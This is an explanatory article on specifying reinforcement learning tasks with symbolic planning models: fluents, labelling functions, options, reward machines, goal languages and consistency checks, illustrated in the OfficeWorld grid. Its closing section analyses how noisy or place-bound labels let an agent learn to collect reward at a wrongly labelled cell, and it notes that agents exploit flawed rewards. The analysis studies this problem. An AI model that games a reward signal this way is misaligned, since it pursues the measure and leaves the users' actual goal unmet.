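# Specifying reinforcement learning tasks with symbolic planning models instead of hand-written rewards

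## Rewards, planning models and the proposal to specify tasks with symbols

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot arm or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, sees what happens and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. The designer has to write the reward function that produces these numbers, and this function is their main way of stating the task.

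In symbolic task specification, a designer describes the environment once, as a list of facts that can be true or false (the robot has coffee, the mail has arrived) and a list of actions that change those facts. Each task is then a short statement of which facts should be true at the end, and a program computes the reward from that statement. The symbolic part of the method comes from automated planning, the area of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* and called it "taskable" reinforcement learning.

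### An agent, a grid and a reward

Researchers in this area test many of their ideas in OfficeWorld, a toy environment from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). The map is 12 cells wide and 9 high, with walls between some of the cells. Two cells hold coffee machines, one holds the mail and one is the office. Four more are labelled A, B, C and D, and another six hold decorations, which the agent breaks if it steps on them. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee when it reaches a coffee machine and delivers whatever it is carrying when it reaches the office, without needing a separate command for either.

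Illanes and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for an ordinary step and −10 for stepping onto a decoration or trying to walk through a wall. They describe the decorated cells as places where the robot should not step, but the penalty only discourages stepping there. It is nine points larger than the penalty for an ordinary step, so an agent that maximizes its total undiscounted reward will cross a decoration whenever the way around is more than nine steps longer.

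The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ (above 0 and at most 1), and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

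A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the thing the agent learns. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run, and that score is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full, so a route of 14 ordinary steps in OfficeWorld has a return of −14. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

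The agent starts without r or p and learns from the moves it makes. Q-learning, which produced most of the OfficeWorld results, keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for every state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Once the estimates are good, the agent only has to pick the action with the largest entry in each state.

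A new task normally means training from scratch, because every entry in the table is a forecast of reward under one particular reward function. Suppose the agent has learned to fetch coffee and its owner now wants the mail. What the agent learned about the walls is stored only in its forecasts of reward for fetching coffee, which don't apply to fetching the mail. So the owner has to program a new reward function whose best policy would fetch the mail, and the agent has to train again. In the poster for *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) write that an expert designs rewards with a working model of the environment in mind, and has to redo most of that work for each new task. They propose writing the expert's model down.

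### Facts, actions and plans

Such a written model, called a domain model, consists of a set of fluents and a set of symbolic actions. A fluent is a proposition about the world that can become true or false, such as have-coffee. A planning state S is the set of fluents that are currently true, and any fluent outside it counts as false.

Four sets of fluents define each action. The preconditions pre+ must be true before the action and the preconditions pre− must be false. The effects eff+ become true and the effects eff− become false. Two of the nine OfficeWorld actions look like this:

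| Action | pre+ | pre− | eff+ | eff− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get-coffee | none | none | have-coffee | none |
| deliver-coffee | have-coffee | none | delivered-coffee, at-office | have-coffee |

An action applies in S when S contains all of pre+ and none of pre−. Applying it produces the state

S′ = (S ∖ eff−) ∪ eff+

Applying an action removes the fluents in eff− from the state, adds the ones in eff+, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the action does not apply, the result is undefined. In the empty state, deliver-coffee does not apply because have-coffee is not true. Get-coffee does apply and gives {have-coffee}. Deliver-coffee then applies, removing have-coffee and leaving {delivered-coffee, at-office}.

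A planning task adds an initial state I and a goal G = ⟨G+, G−⟩ to the domain. A state satisfies the goal when it contains every fluent in G+ and none in G−. A sequential plan is a list of actions that can be applied in order, starting from I, to reach such a state. If the task is to bring coffee and mail to the office, the goal is ⟨{delivered-coffee, delivered-mail}, ∅⟩, and one plan is get-coffee, get-mail, deliver-coffee, deliver-mail. Planning programs find such plans automatically.

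The domain model does not include cells, walls or directions. This keeps the model short, but the planner cannot account for distance. Get-coffee may take three moves or thirty, depending on where the robot stands, but the planner treats both cases the same, so the plan above fetches the coffee first even when the robot is standing next to the mail.

A partial-order plan removes this arbitrary choice by specifying a set of actions and only the ordering constraints that the goal needs. In the example, get-coffee must come before deliver-coffee, and get-mail must come before deliver-mail. Six orderings of the four actions satisfy both constraints, and each is a valid sequential plan. The task of visiting A, B, C and D has no ordering constraints, so all 24 orderings are valid. A component with access to the grid can then choose the order that suits the robot's position.

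### Labels, options and reward machines

The labelling function L connects the domain model, which uses fluents, to the agent, which works with cells and moves. L takes a low-level state s and returns the set of fluents that hold there. If a robot is on A, has the mail and has visited no other named place, L(s) is {at-A, visited-A, have-mail}. Many low-level states share the same labels because L drops the exact position. In a grid, a few lines of code can compute L without error, but labels computed from cameras or other sensors will sometimes be wrong.

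An option is a learned skill for one subtask. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) developed the framework because an ordinary MDP represents only actions that last a single time step. In Illanes and colleagues' version, an option has its own policy, a reward function for training that policy, and a set of states in which it stops. For example, an agent can use the option "walk to the office" to deliver either coffee or mail, because the moves are the same. A meta-controller is a policy that chooses the next option whenever the current one stops. The agent can learn the meta-controller by reinforcement learning too.

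A reward machine addresses a different problem, which is memory. Suppose the task is "get coffee, then go to the office", with a reward of 1 on completion, and the agent observes only its position. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces one run. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, then moves down twice to the office at (4, 4) and receives the reward. If it had gone straight down from the start, it would have reached the same cell but received nothing. No function of position can distinguish the two runs, so the reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history.

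The reward machine supplies the missing memory with a small finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state according to what it reads. Here it reads fluents from the labelling function. The coffee machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues has four states:

- u₀: no coffee yet.
- u₁: the agent has been to a coffee machine.
- u₂: the agent has broken a decoration. No later event leads out of this state or earns any reward.
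- u₃: the agent has reached the office after getting coffee. Entering this state pays 1.

In the run above the machine stays in u₀ at the start, moves to u₁ when the agent reaches (3, 6), waits there for two steps, and moves to u₃ at the office. Every other transition pays 0. (Breaking a decoration forfeits the task here, whereas in the 2020 version of OfficeWorld it only costs 10.)

If the agent bases its choices on the pair (s, u), its own state and the machine's, the reward becomes Markovian again and standard algorithms work. A grid of 108 cells with four machine states has at most 432 such pairs. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, point out that treating each pair as a separate state is somewhat wasteful, because the agent has to relearn in u₁ where moving left leads after already learning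 it in u₀. A machine with a single state can represent any ordinary Markovian reward, and larger ones can handle sequences, loops and conditions. But a finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times some fluent has been true.

Another way to supply the memory is to put it in the agent's state. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the robot holds coffee only if it has visited the coffee machine and has not been to the office since, so whether it holds coffee is a fact about the past. In the 2020 paper, the low-level state records whether the robot holds coffee, along with past deliveries and visits. A goal can then express "coffee, then office" by referring only to the final state, because delivered-coffee becomes true only if the two events happened in that order.

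### Taskable reinforcement learning

Illanes and colleagues define a taskable environment as an ordinary MDP with a set P of fluents, a labelling function L, and a number R, the goal reward, which the agent may receive as a bonus when it finishes a task. A task is a final-state goal ⟨G+, G−⟩, where G+ lists the fluents that must be true at the end and G− lists those that must be false. The agent completes the task by reaching any state whose labels meet both conditions, and the reward function follows directly from the goal.

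An engineer who understands the environment then writes the fluents, the labelling function and the symbolic actions once, and a user who may know nothing about reinforcement learning writes as many goals as needed. The OfficeWorld model has fourteen fluents, which cover what the robot is holding and has delivered, where it is, and which places it has visited. A goal can require each fluent to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, which makes 3¹⁴ possible conditions, or nearly 4.8 million. Many of these are useless (the robot can't be at A and B at once, for example), but the user can specify any of the others without anyone changing the reward code. For example, "deliver the mail and finish with no coffee in hand" is written ⟨{delivered-mail}, {have-coffee}⟩.

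The definition of a taskable environment contains no preconditions or effects. The fluents and their labels are enough to turn a goal into a reward. The symbolic actions let a planner find a route to the goal so that the agent can learn faster. An error in the labels can therefore corrupt the task itself, while an error in an action's stated effects makes the planner's guidance misleading but doesn't change the reward.

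Some of the reward is still written by hand. Somebody chose the −1 for a step and the −10 for a decoration, and these values apply to every task in the environment. Whether the best policy under the computed reward reaches the user's goal depends on how the engineer has set these values along with γ and R. Users can also only specify goals with the fluents the engineer has defined, so if no fluent records whether the coffee is still hot, nobody can ask for hot coffee. The user still has to wait for some training, though much less if the agent already has good options from earlier tasks.

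Writing a planning model instead of a reward may well not be worth the effort for a single task. Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022), who also combine planning with reinforcement learning in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, count it as an advantage of reinforcement learning that it needs only a specification of rewards, and as a drawback of planning that somebody must write the domain down first. Illanes and colleagues instead see the reward as the burden. The two views are compatible because a domain model is written once for an environment, while a hand-written reward is new work for each task, so the model is easier to justify when the environment will be used for many tasks.

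Learning in a taskable environment differs from multi-task reinforcement learning, despite the similar names. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent faces a stream of different MDPs drawn from a probability distribution and should get better over time at handling new ones. The environment's dynamics can change from one MDP to the next. In a taskable environment, the dynamics stay fixed, only the goal changes, and the agent receives the goal as an explicit description.

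Multi-goal reinforcement learning is closer to this proposal. The agent learns one policy that should reach any goal in a fixed set from any state, and each goal has its own reward function, test for success and list of descriptive features. Illanes and colleagues call that approach state-centric and their own property-centric, because their users compose new goals on demand from properties of states. The distinction is less sharp than those labels suggest, since a multi-goal agent that took the lists G+ and G− as its descriptive features would belong to both fields. The proposal still differs in that users write goals in a fixed, readable vocabulary that a planner can reason over.

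### Where the idea came from

Researchers had been combining planning and reinforcement learning for two decades by 2020. Ryan and Pendrith's *RL-TOPS* presented a robot-learning architecture that split complex tasks into simple learned behaviours and reused them across problems, so that the robot did not have to learn every new task from scratch. According to Illanes and colleagues, *Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies* (Ryan, 2002) was the first work to use a symbolic planning model to define tasks, break them into parts and guide the learner. The 2020 paper by Illanes and colleagues drops three strong assumptions of Ryan's method: that the planner specifies what to do in every possible high-level state, that an action's preconditions stay true the whole time the action runs, and that the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere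 else.

Illanes and colleagues also describe a 2008 system by Grounds and Kudenko that coupled a planner to a learning agent. The planner made an initial plan and replanned whenever a precondition failed, and the system adjusted the agent's reward along the way.

A group including Rodrigo Toro Icarte and Sheila McIlraith, who also wrote the 2020 paper with two others, introduced reward machines in 2018. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, explains the motivation. Since "someone must program those reward functions", there is little reason to hide the program's structure from the agent. An agent that can see that coffee delivery has two stages can learn them separately. But someone still had to design a reward machine for each task.

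In the 2019 papers by Illanes and colleagues, the user gave a goal, a planner found a plan, and the system turned the plan into a reward machine that gave the agent a reward of 1 once it had carried out the plan. Illanes, Yan and colleagues argued in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a plan communicates a task to an agent better than the bare goal does. Their 2020 version instead computes the reward from the goal and uses the plan only as guidance. An agent that found a solution the planner had missed received no reward for it under the 2019 scheme, but under the 2020 scheme it receives the same goal reward however it reaches the goal.

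Researchers still use OfficeWorld, as Parac and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments, but they have also paired fluents with learned skills in larger settings. *SCALAR* (2026) combines planning guided by a language model with deep reinforcement learning, and defines each skill by preconditions and effects over facts such as having five pieces of wood or having placed a table. It starts from the observation that when a designer writes a reward for "craft an iron pickaxe", the code already checks an inventory, so a kind of labelling function exists before anyone decides to use symbols.

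## Writing the domain model and the goal

Code that already checks an inventory supplies some of the facts a domain model needs. The engineer still has to decide which facts to name as fluents, which symbolic actions to write and which learned skill carries out each action. These decisions determine which goals a user can state and how often the planner's predictions come true.

### Choosing the fluents

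Illanes and colleagues want a fluent for any property that affects what actions do or what they cost, or that matters to the person setting the tasks. Their fourteen OfficeWorld fluents cover:

- what the robot is carrying: have-coffee, have-mail
- which named place it is standing on, if any: at-office, at-A, at-B, at-C, at-D
- what has happened so far: delivered-coffee, delivered-mail, visited-office, visited-A, visited-B, visited-C, visited-D

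The fluents in the last group are memory fluents, which stay true from the moment they become true until the attempt ends. The low-level state has to record every event that a memory fluent describes, which makes the learning problem bigger. The grid has 108 cells, and the state also stores two facts about what the robot is carrying and seven about the past. This allows up to 108 × 2⁹ = 55,296 low-level states. Many of these can't occur (a robot can't have delivered coffee without visiting the office), but each further memory fluent doubles the bound. The reward machine for the coffee task gave at most 432 combinations, because it stores only what that one task needs.

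None of the fourteen fluents describes decorations, so a user can't write a goal that forbids breaking them. The same holds for any other harm that no fluent describes.

### Tying actions to skills

OfficeWorld has nine symbolic actions: get-coffee, get-mail, deliver-coffee, deliver-mail, visit-office and a visit action for each of A, B, C and D. Planners usually read such actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain contains the predicates and actions, and a separate problem description contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. Actions can take parameters, so an engineer can write visit(x) once and list the places in the problem description. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a system in which language models draft the domain.

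A symbolic action has no moves in it, so the engineer also has to tie it to an option, the learned skill that carries it out. Illanes and colleagues do this with a map called α. For each action, α gives a pair of lists ⟨C+, C−⟩, and the option stops in any low-level state whose labels include all of C+ and none of C−. A task goal has the same form. Each option is therefore a small task of its own, and one procedure can compute the rewards for options and tasks alike. Here are the two example actions in full:

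| | get-coffee | deliver-coffee |
|---|---|---|
| pre+ | none | have-coffee |
| pre− | none | none |
| eff+ | have-coffee | delivered-coffee, at-office |
| eff− | none | have-coffee |
| α (stop when) | ⟨{have-coffee}, ∅⟩ | ⟨{at-office}, ∅⟩ |

Illanes and colleagues gave deliver-coffee the stopping condition ⟨{at-office}, ∅⟩, leaving out coffee so that other actions could share the skill. Deliver-mail has different preconditions and effects, but the robot carries it out by the same walk, so it gets the same condition. The system creates one option per distinct condition, and an agent that has learned to deliver coffee can therefore deliver mail without further practice. Nine actions need at most eight options, or seven if visit-office also stops at at-office.

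An engineer might more naturally have written ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩. The agent would then have to learn the walk to the office twice, once for coffee and once for mail. The option would also stop before the robot took a step on the second coffee delivery, because delivered-coffee stays true after the first. An option that stops when at-office becomes true works every time, because at-office becomes false when the robot leaves. The action's precondition, not the option, checks that the robot is holding coffee.

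*AI Planning Annotation in Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 2021) does not use the map α. Each option starts only where an action's preconditions hold, and stops when the action's effects hold along with any preconditions it leaves unchanged. In a 20 × 20 grid with eight rooms, this produces 40 options, each for walking from a room to an adjacent corridor. One starts anywhere in room 5 and stops in the corridor to room 3. The engineer has less to write and so is less likely to make a mistake. But in OfficeWorld, deliver-coffee and deliver-mail have different effects, so they would become separate skills again. The map α is therefore worth writing where several actions share the same movement.

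### Stating the goal

No fluent may appear in both lists of a goal ⟨G+, G−⟩, and the task ends the first time the labels satisfy both.

For "deliver coffee and mail", the user writes the goal ⟨{delivered-coffee, delivered-mail}, ∅⟩. If the robot collects both and walks to the office, its labels on arrival are delivered-coffee, delivered-mail, at-office and visited-office. The first two satisfy the goal, and the other two don't affect it. A robot that makes two trips also completes the task but takes more steps.

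The task "Visit A, B, C and D" becomes the goal ⟨{visited-A, visited-B, visited-C, visited-D}, ∅⟩. The task can be stated only because the engineer included memory fluents such as visited-A. No state would satisfy a goal that used at-A, at-B, at-C and at-D instead, because the robot can't be in four places at once.

"Deliver coffee, with no mail in hand at the end" is ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {have-mail}⟩. Forbidding have-mail changes almost nothing in OfficeWorld, because the robot hands over everything it is carrying when it reaches the office, so have-mail is already false when delivered-coffee becomes true. The restriction matters only if an attempt starts with the coffee delivered and the robot holding mail. If the user wanted the robot to leave the mail alone, the goal is ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {delivered-mail}⟩. Because the robot picks up mail automatically, it then has to stay off the mail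 cell until it has delivered the coffee. A user has to know how the environment behaves to choose between these goals.

### What a final state leaves out

A final-state goal is a test on one moment, so it can't directly express a requirement about the route to that moment. If the robot has visited both A and B, the labels are the same whichever came first. Forbidding at-B only means that the robot must not finish at B, and it may cross B as often as it likes on the way. Memory fluents recover some of these requirements:

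| Requirement | Memory fluent | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A, then B | B-after-A (new) | ⟨{B-after-A}, ∅⟩ |
| Deliver coffee without ever entering B | visited-B | ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {visited-B}⟩ |
| Deliver coffee within 50 steps | late (new) | ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {late}⟩ |

The fluent B-after-A becomes true when the robot reaches B after visiting A. The engineer splits visit-B into two actions so that the planner can use this fluent. One applies before the robot has visited A, and the other applies afterwards and adds B-after-A. Both actions can use the same skill because both end at B. The task "coffee, then office" needs no new fluent because delivered-coffee already covers it.

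Forbidding visited-B works because the fluent stays true once the robot has visited B, so one visit rules out success for the rest of the attempt. The engineer must then decide what happens to a robot that can no longer succeed. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine ends the attempt as soon as the agent breaks a decoration. In the experiments by Illanes and colleagues, an attempt restarted only when the robot reached the goal or had taken more than 1,000 steps.

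Of the three, the deadline adds the most states. For the labelling function to compute "late", the low-level state must include a step counter, which multiplies the number of states by about fifty. Step penalties and discounting encourage the agent to hurry, but they don't set a time limit.

Degrees of preference are harder to recover. A state either satisfies a final-state goal or doesn't, and every success earns the same bonus R, so a user can't write "deliver both if possible, otherwise the coffee". *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposed an extension of PDDL for problems where a planner can't achieve all the goals together. It lets users mark goals and constraints as soft, and it adds operators for constraining the course of a plan. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) describes ten of these operators, including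 "within" for deadlines.

Endless tasks have no final state. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points as many times as it could in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. A fixed list of fluents also can't keep an unlimited count, because it has only finitely many combinations. Ordinary reward machines can't keep one either. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) gives the example of an agent that collects mail for some number of people and must then make exactly one coffee for each of them. If the designer caps the number of people, a reward machine can handle the task, but the machine gets larger as the cap rises.

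### When another language is better

In principle, memory fluents can store anything that a reward machine can, because an engineer could add one fluent for each machine state. The choice between the two depends on size and reuse.

Final-state goals are compact for tasks whose parts can be done in any order. The goal "visit A, B, C and D" is a list of four fluents. A reward machine for the same task needs 16 states, one for each set of places the robot may have visited so far. Even the machine for delivering coffee and mail, with the pickups in either order, needs four states and an end state.

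A reward machine suits a strict sequence better than a memory fluent does. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) has a task in which the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. A chain of four states is enough, and it adds memory for that task only. A memory fluent enlarges the state for every task in the environment, so it makes sense for events that will appear in many goals. Reward machines can also give different rewards for intermediate steps. An OfficeWorld task in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three subtasks done in the right order, whereas a final-state goal has only one bonus.

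Temporal logic suits rules about a whole run. In linear temporal logic, G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at some later step". The formula

G ¬decoration ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office)

describes a run that never touches a decoration and reaches a coffee machine and later the office. The user doesn't have to design a machine by hand, since programs can translate many such formulas into reward machines. There are translations into ordinary planning too. Percassi and Gerevini, in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, turn soft constraints on a plan's course into a standard propositional planning problem, so that the user doesn't have to devise the extra bookkeeping.

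But these languages are easy to misuse. Planning.wiki illustrates preferences with a lorry that should ideally visit London before Glasgow, and writes this as "sometime-after London Glasgow". In PDDL3, that condition requires only that every visit to London be accompanied or followed by a visit to Glasgow. A lorry that goes to Glasgow, then London, then Glasgow again satisfies it, and so does one that never goes to London. A list of facts that should hold at the end is harder to get wrong, which is a good reason to use one whenever it can express the task.

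### What people's own goals require

How often final-state goals are enough depends on what people want to ask for. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games by hand into a formal language. They began with plain PDDL but moved away from it when they found game elements that had no clear counterpart in it.

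Every program in their language must contain gameplay preferences, which describe what the player should do, and scoring rules. Setup instructions and ending conditions are optional. The preprint, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), gives the full grammar, in which a preference takes one of two forms. An "at-end" preference is a condition on the last state, much like a final-state goal. A "then" preference describes a series of consecutive states, using three main operators:

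- "once": a condition holds in a single state.
- "hold": a condition holds in every state until the next part of the series begins.
- "hold-while": a condition holds throughout while other conditions come true in a given order.

Describing a throw requires the second form, because no test on the last state can distinguish a ball the player threw into a bin from one the player placed there. The researchers write a throw as three conditions in order: `once`, the player holds the ball; `hold`, the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it; `once`, the ball has stopped. The middle condition, an object moving while nobody holds it, appeared 62 times in the data set, more than any other structure.

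One participant's game had several features that final-state goals lack. A green golf ball had to stay near the door for the whole game. The player stood beside it and threw dodgeballs at a bin, earning 10 points for each different one that came to rest inside. The game ended after three different objects, or when the player threw the same dodgeball twice. An engineer could encode all this with memory fluents for each ball, but the number of fluents would grow with every object and rule.

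The study's design accounts for some of this complexity. The instructions required a scoring system, so the presence of one in every game is weak evidence about goals in general, and a room full of balls encourages throwing. The researchers also left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model. But participants included sequences without being told to, so the study is reasonable evidence that a user who can only describe final states will sometimes be unable to ask for what they want.

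Davidson and colleagues also checked their translations against recordings of people playing. Of the 249 components in the 98 programs, 226 were satisfied in at least one participant's play. Eighty-six participants satisfied at least one component of their own game, and 56 satisfied every component. This suggests that the programs capture much of what people meant, although the check can't reveal a condition that the translators missed. Some goals may be impossible to translate, such as "I want to do well in school," for which the researchers see no obvious program.

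### Testing the model against the environment

However the user states the task, the planner relies on the effects listed for each action. Illanes and colleagues call a symbolic model consistent if those effects always match what the trained skills do. Suppose an action applies in the low-level state sᵢ, and an optimal policy for its option may stop in the state sₜ. The labels must then satisfy

L(sₜ) = (L(sᵢ) ∖ eff−) ∪ eff+

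This has to hold for every action, every state in which the action applies and every state in which the option might stop, so a single mismatch makes the model inconsistent. The option must also stop with probability 1.

The OfficeWorld actions written out above fail this test. In the following cases, the route crosses no other marked cell:

| Labels at the start | Action | Labels the model predicts | Actual labels |
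|---|---|---|---|
| at-A, visited-A | get-coffee | at-A, visited-A, have-coffee | visited-A, have-coffee |
| have-coffee | deliver-coffee | delivered-coffee, at-office | delivered-coffee, at-office, visited-office |
| have-coffee, have-mail | deliver-coffee | have-mail, delivered-coffee, at-office | delivered-coffee, delivered-mail, at-office, visited-office |

A robot that starts at A has to leave A to fetch coffee, but get-coffee does not make at-A false, so the robot is still at A in the model afterward. The effects of deliver-coffee do not include visited-office or the delivery of any mail the robot is carrying. Illanes and colleagues note an inconsistency only in their other test environment, a Minecraft-like grid. There, a robot carrying wood turns it into a plank whenever it walks across a tool bench, even if it needs the wood for something else.

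These errors don't change the reward, but they remove a guarantee. Illanes and colleagues prove that an agent following a plan in the best way the plan allows will reach the goal with probability 1. The proof assumes a consistent model, and the model in their own running example is not consistent.

How much damage these errors do depends on the goal. An effect missing from the model can spoil a plan only if the fluent it changes appears in the goal or in a precondition of a later step. The plan for delivering coffee and mail still works despite all three errors, since the robot has completed the task by the time it arrives at the office. But suppose the robot is at A and the user wants it to finish at A with coffee, so the goal is ⟨{at-A, have-coffee}, ∅⟩. The planner returns the one-step plan get-coffee, which leaves the robot at the coffee machine with the goal unmet. The planner can also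 return a plan for an impossible task. Under the faulty model, get-coffee followed by deliver-coffee achieves ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {visited-office}⟩, but the robot cannot deliver coffee to the office without visiting it.

Most of the repair is bookkeeping:

| | get-coffee | deliver-coffee | deliver-both |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre+ | none | have-coffee | have-coffee, have-mail |
| pre− | have-coffee | have-mail | none |
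| eff+ | have-coffee | delivered-coffee, at-office, visited-office | delivered-coffee, delivered-mail, at-office, visited-office |
| eff− | at-office, at-A, at-B, at-C, at-D | have-coffee, at-A, at-B, at-C, at-D | have-coffee, have-mail, at-A, at-B, at-C, at-D |

Actions that move the robot now make its old location false. The new precondition on get-coffee handles the case where the robot is at A and already has coffee. The option then stops immediately and the robot stays at A, so an action that made at-A false would be wrong. The new action deliver-both is needed because this format can't express "deliver the mail too, if the robot has any". It uses the same walk to the office, so the agent has nothing extra to learn. Deliver-mail, visit-office and the other visit actions need similar changes. With the repaired model, the planner adds visit-A to the plan for finishing at A with coffee.

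A mismatch remains when a skill's side effects depend on the cell where it starts. The best route to the coffee machine may cross B from one cell, making visited-B true, and miss B from another cell with the same labels. The model lists the same effects for both cells, so it can't be right for both. The engineer could penalize the skill for stepping on marked cells, which makes routes longer, or remove visited-B from the model and give up the goals that use it. Illanes and colleagues accept inconsistency outside their proofs. They train agents with imperfect models, and some versions of their system check during a run whether the rest of the plan still works.

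Lee and colleagues use a different test, applied to single moves. Each possible move must either leave the labels unchanged or match one symbolic action, and the model may not contain transitions that the environment lacks. OfficeWorld also fails this test, because stepping off A makes at-A false and none of the nine actions does only that. Lee and colleagues built the learning environments for their experiments from planning problems, so they had a matching model from the start. An engineer who starts with an existing simulator or robot has to find mismatches like those in OfficeWorld case by case.

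## Turning observations into symbols

Even a consistent domain model helps little if the agent gets the current facts wrong. Outside a simulator, the labelling function has to work from camera images and distance readings, and it will make mistakes. Some mistakes barely matter, but others lead the agent to do something its user never asked for.

### Ways to compute the labels

The simplest labelling function is code that looks up the answer in a simulator. The OfficeWorld program stores the robot's coordinates, so the code for at-office only has to compare them with the office's. An engineer usually writes this code, though a language model can too. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, nearly all methods that combine deep reinforcement learning with formal task languages depend on hand-written labelling code. But a robot in a real office has no simulator in which to look up its coordinates.

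A robot can carry a sensor for each fluent instead. The sensor's sensitivity is the probability that it detects an event when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it does not report one when there is none. Parac and colleagues give an example in which both are 99%. Suppose the robot spends equal time in each of the 108 OfficeWorld cells, two of which have coffee machines. In 10,800 steps, it is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the sensor detects 198 of these. In the other 10,600 steps, the sensor gives 106 false alarms. Only 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%, are real. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the figure is 48%. Tasks are often about rare events, so even with a very accurate sensor, about half of the detections that matter to the task can be false.

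Another option is to train a classifier on observations with known labels. Parac and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data from 1,000 random episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). They measured each classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its detections that are real with the share of real events it detects. The average score was 0.95 for mail and 0.94 for coffee, but 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The task was to take coffee to the office without breaking a decoration, so it relied on the two worst classifiers. Agents that used these classifiers never reached the best possible performance, even with a correct hand-written reward machine.

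A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns text. It needs no training data from the environment, so the engineer can ask it whether the robot is holding coffee. It still makes errors, and the engineer has less control over where they occur.

### When wrong labels determine the reward

Labels serve two purposes. During training they can determine the reward, because the agent receives the bonus R when its labels satisfy the goal. The agent can also use them to track its progress through the task, which it may need to do after training as well. An engineer can use a different labelling function for each purpose, such as exact simulator labels for the reward and camera labels for tracking progress.

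Consider first what happens when noisy labels determine the reward. Suppose that in 1% of steps, at random, the labels wrongly satisfy the goal. The chance that a 100-step episode contains at least one such error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that wandered and never reached the goal would therefore appear to succeed in 63% of 100-step episodes, so the recorded success rate would be a very misleading measure of training.

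The effect on what the agent learns is milder, because it can't do anything to make these errors more likely. Suppose each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and a false goal label ends the episode and pays R with probability p. If V(s) is the expected return from state s, and the next state s′ is not the goal, then

V(s) = −1 + pR + (1 − p)V(s′)

Subtracting R from both sides gives

V(s) − R = −1 + (1 − p)(V(s′) − R)

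The errors act like a discount factor of 1 − p on the step penalties, so the shortest route to the real goal is still the best one, but the incentive to take it weakens with distance. With p = 0.01, an agent that wanders without reaching the goal accumulates an average penalty of 100 before a false label ends the episode. The average penalty is about 13 for a 14-step route to the goal and about 95 for a 300-step route. A learning algorithm could easily miss the five-point difference between the 300-step route and wandering.

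Requiring several fluents in a goal makes false successes less likely. If delivered-coffee and delivered-mail each have an independent 1% error rate, both are wrong in the same step only once in 10,000 steps on average, and about 1% of 100-step episodes contain a false success. Most of this protection is lost if the system builds its memory fluents from noisy labels, because once a false detection sets delivered-coffee to true, it stays true for the rest of the episode. After 100 steps, each fluent has a 63% chance of having become true by mistake, and the chance that both have is about 40%.

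Errors tied to a place are much more dangerous, because the agent can learn to go there. Suppose the office is 14 steps away and the labelling function mistakes a cell 3 steps away for it. If the goal is at-office, the agent's return is R − 14 for reaching the real office and R − 3 for reaching the wrong cell. The best policy under this reward is to go to the wrong cell, and further training makes the agent do so more reliably.

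Even if the error occurs on only one visit in five, an agent that steps off the cell and back on again needs five visits on average to get the false label. The first visit takes 3 steps and each later one takes 2, for a total of 11, still fewer than 14. An agent that spent equal time in all 108 cells would see a false office label in only 0.2% of steps. That is a fifth of the error rate in the random case, but here the errors change which behaviour is best. Agents exploit flaws in hand-written rewards in the same way.

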